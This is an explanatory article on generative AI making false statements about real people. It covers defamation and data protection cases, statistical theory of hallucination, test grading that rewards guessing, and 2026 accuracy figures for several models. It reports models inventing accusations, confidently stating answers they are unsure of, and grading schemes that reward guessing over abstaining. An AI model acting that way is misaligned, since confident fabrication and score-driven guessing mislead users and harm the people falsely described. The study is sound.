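# Accuracy duties for generative AI: false statements about real people and the disclosure of known limitations

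## What counts as a false statement about a person?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce new text, images or sound in response to a request. Well-known examples include the chatbots ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Copilot (Microsoft), and the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. People use these systems to look up other people, and some of the answers are false. The errors range from a wrong date of birth to an invented conviction for murder or child abuse. Since 2023, some of the people affected have complained to privacy regulators or brought defamation claims. The companies reply, among other things, that they warn users about mistakes. The main dispute is whether such a warning satisfies a legal duty of accuracy.

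### How a system comes to describe a person

A chatbot is built on a large language model. A developer makes one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous collection of text. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make that token more probable next time. After a very large number of these steps, the network can continue almost any text fluently. To write, the system picks a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

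A network at this stage continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. The developer therefore tunes it to answer, first by training it to imitate good answers that people have written to sample questions. Then human raters, or a second model standing in for them, compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The tuned model replies in a helpful, assured tone, even on subjects about which the training text contained very little.

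A language model holds no discrete, retrievable records about individuals, as the law professor Theodore Christakis explained in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (2024). It generates statements about a person from statistical correlations in its training text, so no one can correct a false statement by overwriting a single field, as a clerk could in a customer database.

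The model is also only one component of the product. Christakis, following the data protection authority in Hamburg, distinguishes it from the surrounding system, which includes the user interface, input and output filters, and often retrieval. With retrieval, the system first fetches documents, usually by web search, and adds them to the model's input, and the model composes its answer from them. Without retrieval, the answer comes from the trained numbers alone. Retrieval lets a system use recent information and link to its sources, and it can stop the system from repeating an invented story. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had killed two of his sons no longer appeared once ChatGPT searched the web for his name. But the model can still misread the documents, and several of the errors below arose in systems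 that had access to the web.

### The terms

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a generative model that is false or has no support in its sources. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes factuality, meaning correctness about the world, from faithfulness, meaning adherence to the text supplied. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and the summary says the regulator rejected it, the summary is unfaithful, which a reader can confirm from the article alone. A summary can also be faithful but false, as when it accurately repeats a web page's libel about someone. Cossio adds that the output often carries no sign of which parts the model made up.

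The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the British law modelled on it define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Canadian law uses the term "personal information". The information need not be true, so an invented conviction attached to a real person's name still relates to that person. A description such as "the mayor of" a particular town can identify someone without a name.

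The provider is the company that develops a model or offers it to the public under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own work or service. If a bank builds a customer assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the customer who types the question is the user. European data protection law has a separate category, the controller, for the party that decides why and how personal data are processed. For the consumer version of ChatGPT, this is OpenAI. Christakis notes that when a deployer uses the model through a programming interface, the two companies may be joint or separate controllers, or one may only process data on the other's behalf, depending on the facts.

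The person described in a false answer may never have opened the product, agreed to its terms or seen the warning under the text box. They may learn of the answer only by accident, when a colleague mentions it or a booking is cancelled.

### Four kinds of falsehood

It helps to sort the known cases by how much true material the false statement contains.

Some false statements are almost entirely invented. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One example concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. ChatGPT said that he was at Georgetown University and that a former student had accused him of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a class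 trip to Alaska, and it quoted a *Washington Post* article of 21 March 2018. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) wrote that he had never taught at Georgetown, had never taken students to Alaska or anywhere else, and had never faced such an accusation from anyone. The article did not exist. A *Washington Post* report preserved in the AI Incident Database adds that three of the five examples appeared to be false, with citations to nonexistent articles in three newspapers. The *Post*'s reporters did find a story from that month in which Turley talked about a former student, but it had nothing to do with harassment.

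The quotation and the date did the most to make the false claim believable, because careful readers look for such details. *It's not a lie, says generative AI*, a commentary by the law firm Clayton Utz, reports that someone entered the same query in Microsoft's Bing, which combined a language model with web search. Bing repeated the claim and cited as proof a genuine newspaper column in which Turley himself said he had been falsely accused.

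ChatGPT's false account of Brian Hood contained far more truth. Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne, had years earlier alerted the authorities and the press to foreign bribery by agents of Securency, a banknote-printing business then owned by Australia's central bank. ChatGPT's answers described the scandal correctly but reversed his role, presenting him as involved in paying the bribes, convicted and sent to prison. Fortune (2023) reported that his constituents told him about the answers. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first formal step towards a defamation case in Australia.

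Hood never sued. Browning (2026) recounts in *Libel by Chatbot?* that a later version of ChatGPT correctly described him as the whistleblower and cited the court judgment that praised him. Hood felt that his publicity campaign had achieved its purpose. Money was also a factor, as was the difficulty of proving publication. Wilding (2024) singles out the problem of showing that the text reached anyone beyond the first user, or at least an audience large enough to justify substantial damages. Newspapers have circulation figures, but a chatbot composes each answer separately for one person, so the claimant cannot count how many people received a similar one.

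In 2024 Martin Bernklau, who had reported from German courtrooms for years, typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it would present the articles on his culture blog, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. The answers falsely described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler of widows. These were defendants in trials he had covered. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home. This correct personal data made the false accusations more dangerous.

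Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), attributes the confusion to word association. Bernklau's byline had appeared for years alongside accounts of abuse, violence and fraud, so those were the most probable words around his name. This explanation is plausible, but it presumes that the articles were in the training text, which the companies do not disclose. If Thorne is right, the same could happen to judges, defence lawyers and anyone else whose work involves offenders, a risk that heise online also points out.

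Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person counted as the author. A data protection official in Bavaria then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared but returned a few days later. By late September 2024, Microsoft had installed a prepared reply to questions about him that described the error and cleared him of the crimes.

In the remaining kind of false statement, every component may be true. Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran, teaches aviation and runs a business as "the Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and went to prison for it. In 2023 Bing displayed a paragraph that listed the professor's degrees, followed by the sentence "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The professor sued Microsoft. In *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on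 Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh wrote that he knew of no other site that connected the two men. An ordinary results page would have listed them one under the other, but Bing joined their histories with "however", as if they were the same person.

AI can also confuse people whose names match only in part. In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) traced the claim to an AI summary that mixed his biography with another man's, who apparently shared only his surname. The First Nation apologised. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026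 but dropped the case on 29 July, so no court ruled on it.

Lawyers sort these cases differently. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, divides them into libel by hallucination, juxtaposition, misquotation and omission, and puts Hood under hallucination. That scheme suits a courtroom, where the question is what the words conveyed. Sorting cases by the true material they draw on is more useful for asking what could have prevented the error. The Turley story had no source that a publisher could have corrected. The pages about the two Battles needed no correction, because the mistake was in combining them.

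What counts as a false statement is not always clear, and newer lawsuits keep testing the question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes suits over summaries that allegedly overstate the allegations in real published documents, a complaint long familiar from libel cases against newspapers. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews was still describing him in June 2026 as serving a life sentence. He has not yet proved this, but if he does, it will be hard to treat such errors as an early problem confined to the chatbots of 2023.

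Out-of-date facts are usually a less serious kind of false statement. A model's training text ends on some date, so a model that answers without consulting newer sources may describe a former employer or a dissolved marriage as current. The error becomes serious when the model reports a criminal charge but not its dismissal, which is close to what Browning calls libel by omission.

### Two meanings of accuracy

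Engineers and lawyers use "accuracy" to mean different things, which causes much confusion. In its consultation text *Generative AI third call for evidence*, the British privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reserves "statistical accuracy" for the performance of the system. Testers measure this as the percentage of the system's answers that match known correct ones. In data protection law, accuracy means that personal data are correct and, where necessary, up to date.

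Suppose a system answers a million questions about people in a day and gets 99% of them right. That would be a good test score, but it leaves 10,000 false answers. A person described in one of those gains nothing from the 990,000 correct answers and can still ask the company to account for the statement. The average can also mislead because errors may be spread unevenly. The error rate for Bernklau was far above 1%. Questions about someone with a byline like his may repeatedly produce false answers, while questions about millions of other people never do.

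The law does not require a system to be perfectly accurate, and the ICO holds that the level of accuracy needed depends on the system's purpose. In its view, a tool that suggests plots to game designers may attach invented facts to real people, but a tool that summarises customer complaints must reflect the documents and be correct about the customer. The more users rely on a model for information rather than inspiration, the more weight accuracy should have in its design. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because people use it for both and the provider does not know in advance which they will want.

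### Three bodies of law

Data protection law protects people against the misuse of information about them, partly by requiring organisations to keep that information accurate enough for its purpose. Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false statements made to others, as do the personality rights recognised in countries such as Germany. Consumer protection law protects people who buy or use a product against misleading claims about what it can do.

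A single answer can fall under more than one of defamation, data protection and consumer law, but these laws cover different problems. A wrong date of birth seldom hurts anyone's reputation, so defamation law is of little use against it. In April 2024, however, the privacy organisation noyb filed a data protection complaint against OpenAI in Austria over such an error. A company that advertises its chatbot as reliable when it is not may break consumer law even if the chatbot has never mentioned a real person.

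## Why do language models invent facts about people?

Some false statements come from errors in the training text, since a model trained on a page that libels someone can repeat the libel. But the accusation against Turley had no source, so more accurate training text would not have prevented it. Research since 2023 has traced this kind of invention to how developers train models to predict text and to the tests developers use to evaluate them. Other researchers have found signals inside models that affect whether a model answers a question about a name or declines.

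### Facts that follow no pattern

Language models can learn the rules of spelling and arithmetic, so a model can get a sum right that never appeared in its training text. No rule predicts a person's birthday, so the model can only guess if the date was not in that text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

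Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already worked out how often such errors must occur in a base model, which can continue text but which its developer has not yet tuned to answer questions. Their result assumes the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it produces with a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. Training pushes a base model towards calibration, because a model that gives a group of statements too much or too little probability can predict text better by correcting the error.

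The argument also uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If many items appear only once, there are probably many others that the sample missed.

A corpus about 1,000 people might contain 1,000 statements of a person's birthday. For 200 of these people, the date appears once, perhaps in an obituary. Another 80 are famous, and their birthdays appear ten times each. The other 720 birthdays don't appear at all. Since 200 of the 1,000 statements give a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would give one that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that are not in the corpus. It cannot tell which of those are true, and each person has 364 wrong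 dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

The calculation divides by the number of statements, not people. If the corpus gave each of the other 800 birthdays ten times, it would contain 8,200 statements, and only 2.4% of them would be one-off facts.

The full bound subtracts three corrections from that share. For at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

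Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact, and miscalibration measures the model's departure from calibration on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term shrinks as the corpus grows. With 1,000 documents it is 0.22, which is more than the 20%, so the bound guarantees nothing for a corpus as small as the one in the example. The third term is tiny for facts that have very many false variants, such as who ate what, where and when. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound guarantees nothing for a corpus of any size. The example therefore shows only how the leading term works. The 2025 paper provides a usable bound for birthdays.

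Kalai and Vempala assumed favorable conditions, in which all the training text is true, the world never changes, and the model writes without being asked a question. They expected more errors under real conditions. They also pointed out that their bound does not apply to facts that appear repeatedly. Most published articles appear in several places, so statistics alone do not force a model to invent references. They suggested the model's limited capacity as one possible cause. Explaining the nonexistent *Washington Post* article about Turley also requires a cause beyond the statistics.

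Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then trained four small neural language models on synthetic biographies that gave a birth date, home town, employer and other details. These models also made fewer false statements when fewer of the facts appeared only once.

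Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small part of the training text. In one model, whose design is unlike that of most chatbots, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. The experiments are better evidence for the theory's explanation of why models invent facts than for repetition as a way to prevent it.

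Some real people are mentioned far more often than others. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 individuals. A fact, such as a person's occupation, counted as learned if the model gave the true value a higher probability than any of the false alternatives. Models had learned more about people with a larger presence on the web, and larger models had learned more than smaller ones. Models would probably learn less about someone whose name appears only in one obituary and the minutes of one public meeting.

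### Writing and judging

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues derives the same result from a more general one, which links writing to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose a tester mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random falsehoods. Any language model can be made to sort them. The tester classes a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

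rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

where miscalibration now means calibration error at that one threshold.

The proof covers both kinds of sorting mistake. If a false statement is sorted as valid, the model gave it a probability above the threshold and will produce it at least that often. If a true statement is sorted as invalid, the model gave it too little probability. But a calibrated model gives about the right total probability to all the statements below the threshold, so the probability missing from the true ones must have gone to false ones in the same group. The factor of two appears because half the test statements are true and half are false.

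This helps predict which errors a base model will make. Misspellings are easy to tell from correct spellings, so base models seldom produce them. But no method can tell a stranger's true birthday from a false one without data that include the date, so attempts to sort such statements into true and false will be wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, which means a base model that states a birthday absent from its training text will almost always be wrong. Longer reasoning helps with some other errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, but it cannot recover the missing date.

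For facts without a pattern, the paper proves a version of the bound that allows for questions and for training text containing the answer "I don't know". The correction that made the bound useless in the birthday example falls from 300/364 to 2/364. With 100 million training examples, a fifth of them one-off facts, the error rate is at least about 18% minus miscalibration. So adding "I don't know" answers to the training text does not solve the problem by itself.

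Everyone has a birthday, but most people have no criminal record, so a calibrated model should seldom attach one to a name. The wording of a question can override this tendency. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins by announcing the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", which no true statement can complete. Volokh's request for at least five cases of harassment, with quotations, probably had a similar effect, because a model with fewer than five real cases to draw on could satisfy it only by making some up.

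### Why tuning leaves some guessing in place

Tuning a model to answer questions makes it invent facts less often, and developers can train it to decline when it lacks the facts. Tuning also appears to make the model less calibrated, as the theory predicts. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before tuning and less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guesswork to how developers grade their models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Declining to answer therefore never scores better on average than guessing, even when the guess is a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but judging by its marking guide, a fair answer with invented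 details could still score higher.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the questions and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made many fewer errors, but o4-mini had a slightly higher accuracy score, so a developer choosing between them on that score would pick the model that makes more errors.

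Training can also encourage models to invent facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models, the automatic graders that stand in for human raters during tuning, can favour confident and detailed answers over accurate ones. Language models used as judges also tend to prefer longer answers, even when those contain errors.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

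Under the new rule, a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain and score zero. The same model should guess under ordinary grading, where answering earns an expected 0.6 points and abstaining still earns zero. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, it should answer even under the new rule, because it can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points.

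| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading: expected score for answering | Threshold of 0.75: expected score for answering | Best choice under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | Answer |

Some school examinations have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated, so that a tester can check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. They also suggest that developers put stated penalties into the popular tests instead of creating another specialised one.

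One gap in the scheme as a safeguard for people is that it penalizes every error equally. A wrong birth date and an invented murder conviction would each lose 3 points. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its categories ignore the size of an error, and the *Nature* version notes that how serious a mistake is depends on the context. A threshold of 0.99, at which a wrong answer loses 99 points, would suit criminal accusations better. The person accused also has no say in setting the threshold, despite bearing most of the harm.

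Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper places part of the responsibility on tests that the whole industry uses. This explains well why a company might be reluctant to release a more cautious model, but the company still chooses which scores to pursue. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, so progress was possible before the tests changed.

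### When a name looks familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for what makes a tuned model decline some questions and invent answers to others. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

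They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. Across all four subjects, some signals were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One signal for unknown names responded to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

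To find out whether these signals affected the answers, the researchers altered them. When they strengthened the unknown-name signal in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined a question about a famous player. When they prevented the model from producing that signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name signal affected refusals less overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

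Part of the explanation is how the model retrieves facts it learned in training. It combines the parts of a name at the name's last token, and later components, called attention heads, draw facts about the person from that position. The unknown-name signal reduced the weight those heads gave to the name.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal, active before the answer began, that partly separated questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. It scored 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. That is too weak to rely on alone, but it gives some warning of an error before the user sees anything. Asking the model directly was less useful, because it leaned towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name it didn't know.

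Research that Anthropic published in 2025 traced the internal steps of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that signals that lead the model to decline to answer appear to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no such sports figure. The name Michael Jordan activated a set of "known answer" signals, which suppressed the default, and the model replied "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer signals for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

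The same work describes an error that arose without interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer signals, which helped to suppress the refusal even though the model had no reliable answer. The model then produced an answer that was plausible for a researcher in his field. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

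These are a few examples from one model, and the researchers had to change the signals by large amounts to get clear effects. Activating the unknown-name signals did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the mechanism they found explains only part of the model's behavior.

Even so, the mechanism suggests that a base model should do worst on people who rarely appear in its training data. A tuned model may decline to discuss those people and answer correctly about the very famous, so the people most at risk from it are probably those whose names are familiar but about whom it has learned few facts. Local politicians, academics and journalists often fit that description, and Hood, Turley and Bernklau all do to some degree. This is an inference, since nobody has published a trace of how a model produced the answers about them, and Ferrando and colleagues left such names out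 of their experiment.

### How retrieval merges identities

With retrieval, a model can look up a birthday that appears on only one web page. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because software could compare the answer with the document and remove any mismatch. In practice, models still add facts that are not in the document, even when told to use only the document.

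Some errors start with the search. A search engine looks for pages that match the words of a name, which several people may share. The system then places passages from the results together in the model's input. A passage taken from the middle of a page may lack the middle name, photograph or place of birth that would have shown which person it described. The user asked about one person, so if nothing in the passages clearly separates two people, the model will most likely combine their details into a single biography.

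Bing's paragraph about Jeffery Battle fits this account closely. Every statement in it would have passed a check against its source, because the sources did report a prison sentence for a man called Battle. A useful check would have to establish whether the sources concern the same person. Companies with similar names can be confused in the same way, and a court in Munich has ruled on a case of merged identity.

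More context can help a model tell which person a name refers to. In some of Staufer's tests, the question opened with up to four known facts about the person, such as citizenship, birthplace and occupation, to reduce the chance that the model would confuse them with someone else. Staufer also cites earlier work in which models invented details when they had little context to identify a person. Many people who look someone up type only a name. A system could ask for another detail, or present two possible people separately.

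Retrieval can also lead a model to overstate what a source supports. A news report may say that prosecutors alleged something, that the accused denied it, and that a court later dismissed the charge. A summary can't include everything, and the accusation is usually the most prominent part. If the summary drops "alleged" or leaves out the dismissal, it turns a careful report into a false statement. In an extreme case, Bing used Turley's own column denying an accusation as proof of that accusation.

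Retrieval also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search may not yield a confident answer, and that a model graded only on right answers still scores higher if it guesses.

### Is invention inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a frequently cited paper, Xu and colleagues argue that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. Cossio accepts the conclusion and sets out the proof, which uses a technique called diagonalisation. The proof starts with a list of every version of a model, one for each stage of its training, and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first version's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second version's answer, and so on. Every version is therefore wrong on at least one question,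 and a more elaborate construction makes every version wrong on infinitely many.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on invented birthdays or convictions. It shows that any model fails to match some possible set of correct answers, which the proof constructs specifically to contradict that model. It also assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the assigned answer is something else, though someone worried about a false accusation would see a great difference between that reply and an invented fact.

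Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied only when either supplied the result and otherwise output "I don't know". Their lower bound on errors does not apply to this system because it is badly calibrated. It puts no probability on the many true statements outside its database, whereas a model trained to match real text has to put some there. Their theorems therefore make errors unavoidable only for calibrated base models, and tuning can move a model away from calibration. Kalai and Vempala had already written in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" (2023) that, despite the title, their result did not mean hallucination was inevitable.

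*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework, on which it builds, has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training text came. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the framework would count a libel in Wikipedia as a fact and a true statement missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination. The theory therefore measures departure from the sources and cannot identify false statements about a person that the sources themselves contain.

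*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) starts from the fact that a system that abstains on every question never hallucinates. It uses computability theory to restate the trade-off between how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer and avoiding falsehoods, but does not claim a new theorem. Kalai and colleagues cite related results showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

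The *Nature* paper shows the trade-off in working products. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each given 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In one condition, each model answered a question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained if not. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but also correct ones, because a model sometimes abstained when its first answer had been right. Such a check should catch many guessed birthdays, because the guesses tend to vary between attempts. It would be less likely to catch an error like the one about Bernklau if the model made the same false association both times.

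## How often are these systems wrong about people?

The models OpenAI released in August and September 2026 make fewer factual errors than their predecessors, but the tests it published with them cover facts in general rather than facts about people specifically. The most detailed figures about people date from 2025. In OpenAI's tests that year, GPT-5-Thinking got 1.0% of the claims in biographies of notable people wrong when it could search the web, and 3.7% when it could not. Those are percentages of individual claims, so the share of biographies that contain an error is much higher.

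### The 2026 figures

In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users two updated models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three sets of test prompts. The first resembles ordinary ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, the second consists of real conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A separate language model with web access checks the responses for factual errors. OpenAI calculates the percentage of claims that are wrong and the percentage of responses with at least one wrong claim.

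Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on all three sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the rest. These relative reductions do not give the error rates themselves, since a fall from 10% to 4% and a fall from 1% to 0.4% are both reductions of 60%. OpenAI chose prompts on which its models were likely to fail, and it warns that the results do not represent everyday use.

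OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a more capable model released in September, reports accuracy only on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI measured whether each new response contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did better than Sol on both measures. But a user who asks about a stranger usually can't tell that the answer is false, and the stranger, who could tell, never sees it. The test therefore probably misses most false statements about little-known people.

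OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark probably measures what the models claim about themselves, not the share of their answers that are false. OpenAI placed it among its alignment tests and wrote there that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is about the ratio between the two scores.

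Even that score changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had lowered Astra's figure to 2% within hours and restored 4.2% by the next evening. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup and run, which is a large variation for a score of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card does not even give the number of test items, which outsiders need to calculate a margin of error.

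Anthropic counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, which is more informative than combining them. In September 2026 it reported results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on closed-book questions, which a model must answer without looking anything up. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower.

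Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its successor gets 65 right and 17 wrong, and declines 18. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. But under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with the threshold set at 50%, each wrong answer cancels a right one, so the net score falls from 50 to 48. People whom the model describes falsely have more reason to care about the rise in wrong answers from 10 to 17 than about the gain in accuracy.

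*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a fact-checked selection from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. The other 29.8% includes both wrong answers and abstentions, so it is not an error rate. Users also cannot rely on a model's tone to tell which answers to doubt. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

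### Tests about people

OpenAI confirmed to four Canadian privacy regulators investigating ChatGPT that it had not measured how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions about people. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company first cited an outside study that found a hallucination rate of 3%. That study measured how often ChatGPT added unsupported material when it summarised a document, so it did not test what happens when a user asks who someone is without supplying a document.

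OpenAI later gave the regulators results from PersonQA, its own set of questions and publicly accessible facts about individuals. OpenAI designed the test to provoke hallucinations and ran it without web search. Accuracy ranged from 15.5% for gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, to 70% for GPT-4.5. The tested models, which did not include GPT-5, averaged 41%.

The small model's other 84.5% may include abstentions as well as false answers. PersonQA also tests only what a model learned in training, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate a chatbot is when it looks people up on the web.

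OpenAI tested GPT-5 with questions that require longer answers. One of the tests, LongFact, has open-ended questions about concepts and objects, and the objects include people. One of OpenAI's examples is "Who is Xochitl Gomez?", about an American actress. An example from the concepts group is about the relationship between Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla, who are both dead, so information about them falls outside the definition of personal data.

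FActScore prompts a language model for a biography, splits the answer into single claims and checks each one against retrieved evidence. "She was born in Leeds in 1970 and trained as an architect" contains three claims, about a place, a year and a profession. If only the year is wrong, the error rate for that sentence is one in three.

Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the results for several models. These are some of the rates for biographies:

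| Model | Claims wrong without web search | Claims wrong with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-Thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Search helped every model in the table, o4-mini most of all. The charts also show higher error rates for biographies than for other subjects. Without search, o4-mini got 2.3% of claims wrong on concepts, 9.6% on objects and 37.7% in biographies. GPT-5-Thinking's rates were lower but rose in the same order, from 1.1% to 1.4% to 3.7%. This fits the theory that models do worst on facts that follow no pattern, such as the dates, places and employers that make up most of a biography.

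Newer models were sometimes less accurate. GPT-4o got 5.6% of biographical claims wrong without search, less than a quarter of the rate for o3, which OpenAI released about a year later.

### From single claims to whole biographies

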